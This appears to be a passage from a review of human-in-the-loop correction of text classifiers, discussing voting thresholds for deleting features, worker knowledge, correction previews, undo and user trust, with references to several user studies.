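| People who must mark a word before the system deletes it | Chance of deleting a misleading word | Chance of deleting a good word |
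|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 65% |
| 3 | 83% | 7% |
| 6 | 17% | Under 0.1% |

With these invented numbers, a threshold of three is far better than a majority. A developer could avoid the problem by asking everyone about every word, but that would take more time. No threshold helps when people share a misunderstanding, as when the crowd's choices in FIND increased gender bias in the abuse classifier.

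Clear instructions can't always give people the knowledge they need for a task. Ghai and colleagues gave workers income statistics and 20 practice cases with the answers, but the workers labelled only about two thirds of the early model's questions correctly. One of the researchers, who knew the data well, got 75% right. In FIND, workers couldn't mark a feature as both relevant and biased, so changing the question would probably have helped more than rewording the instruction about gender words.

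A preview shows what a correction would do before it takes effect, and its value depends on what it measures. In Wu and colleagues' study of local decision pitfalls, participants saw a score on 100 reviews and raised it without improving the classifier. Lee and colleagues instead let users check whether their phrase picked out the errors, so a vague phrase would get a low score. This seems a better design for correcting shortcuts, because the preview doesn't reward people for keeping a cue that raises average accuracy. For a text classifier, a preview could list the posts that a proposed correction applies to and the predictions it would change.

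Being able to undo a correction helps only if people notice that the correction did harm. In the two text experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, participants thought the classifier became more accurate over three rounds, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Even people who gave no feedback and had no reason to expect an update thought so. A user with the same impression would see no reason to undo a bad deletion. The system should therefore report measured changes after each update, preferably on texts from another source, and keep earlier versions so that a developer can restore one.

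Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think it is safer to collect feedback from developers or domain experts than from end users, partly because giving feedback might lower users' trust. They suggest that if end users have to take part, their feedback should be collected indirectly, or in a separate survey that doesn't reveal which system the explanations come from. The later results for text weaken the case for hiding the system. Hiding it would also prevent users from learning whether their corrections worked, and most participants in Smith-Renner and colleagues' studies considered it important to be able to improve the model.
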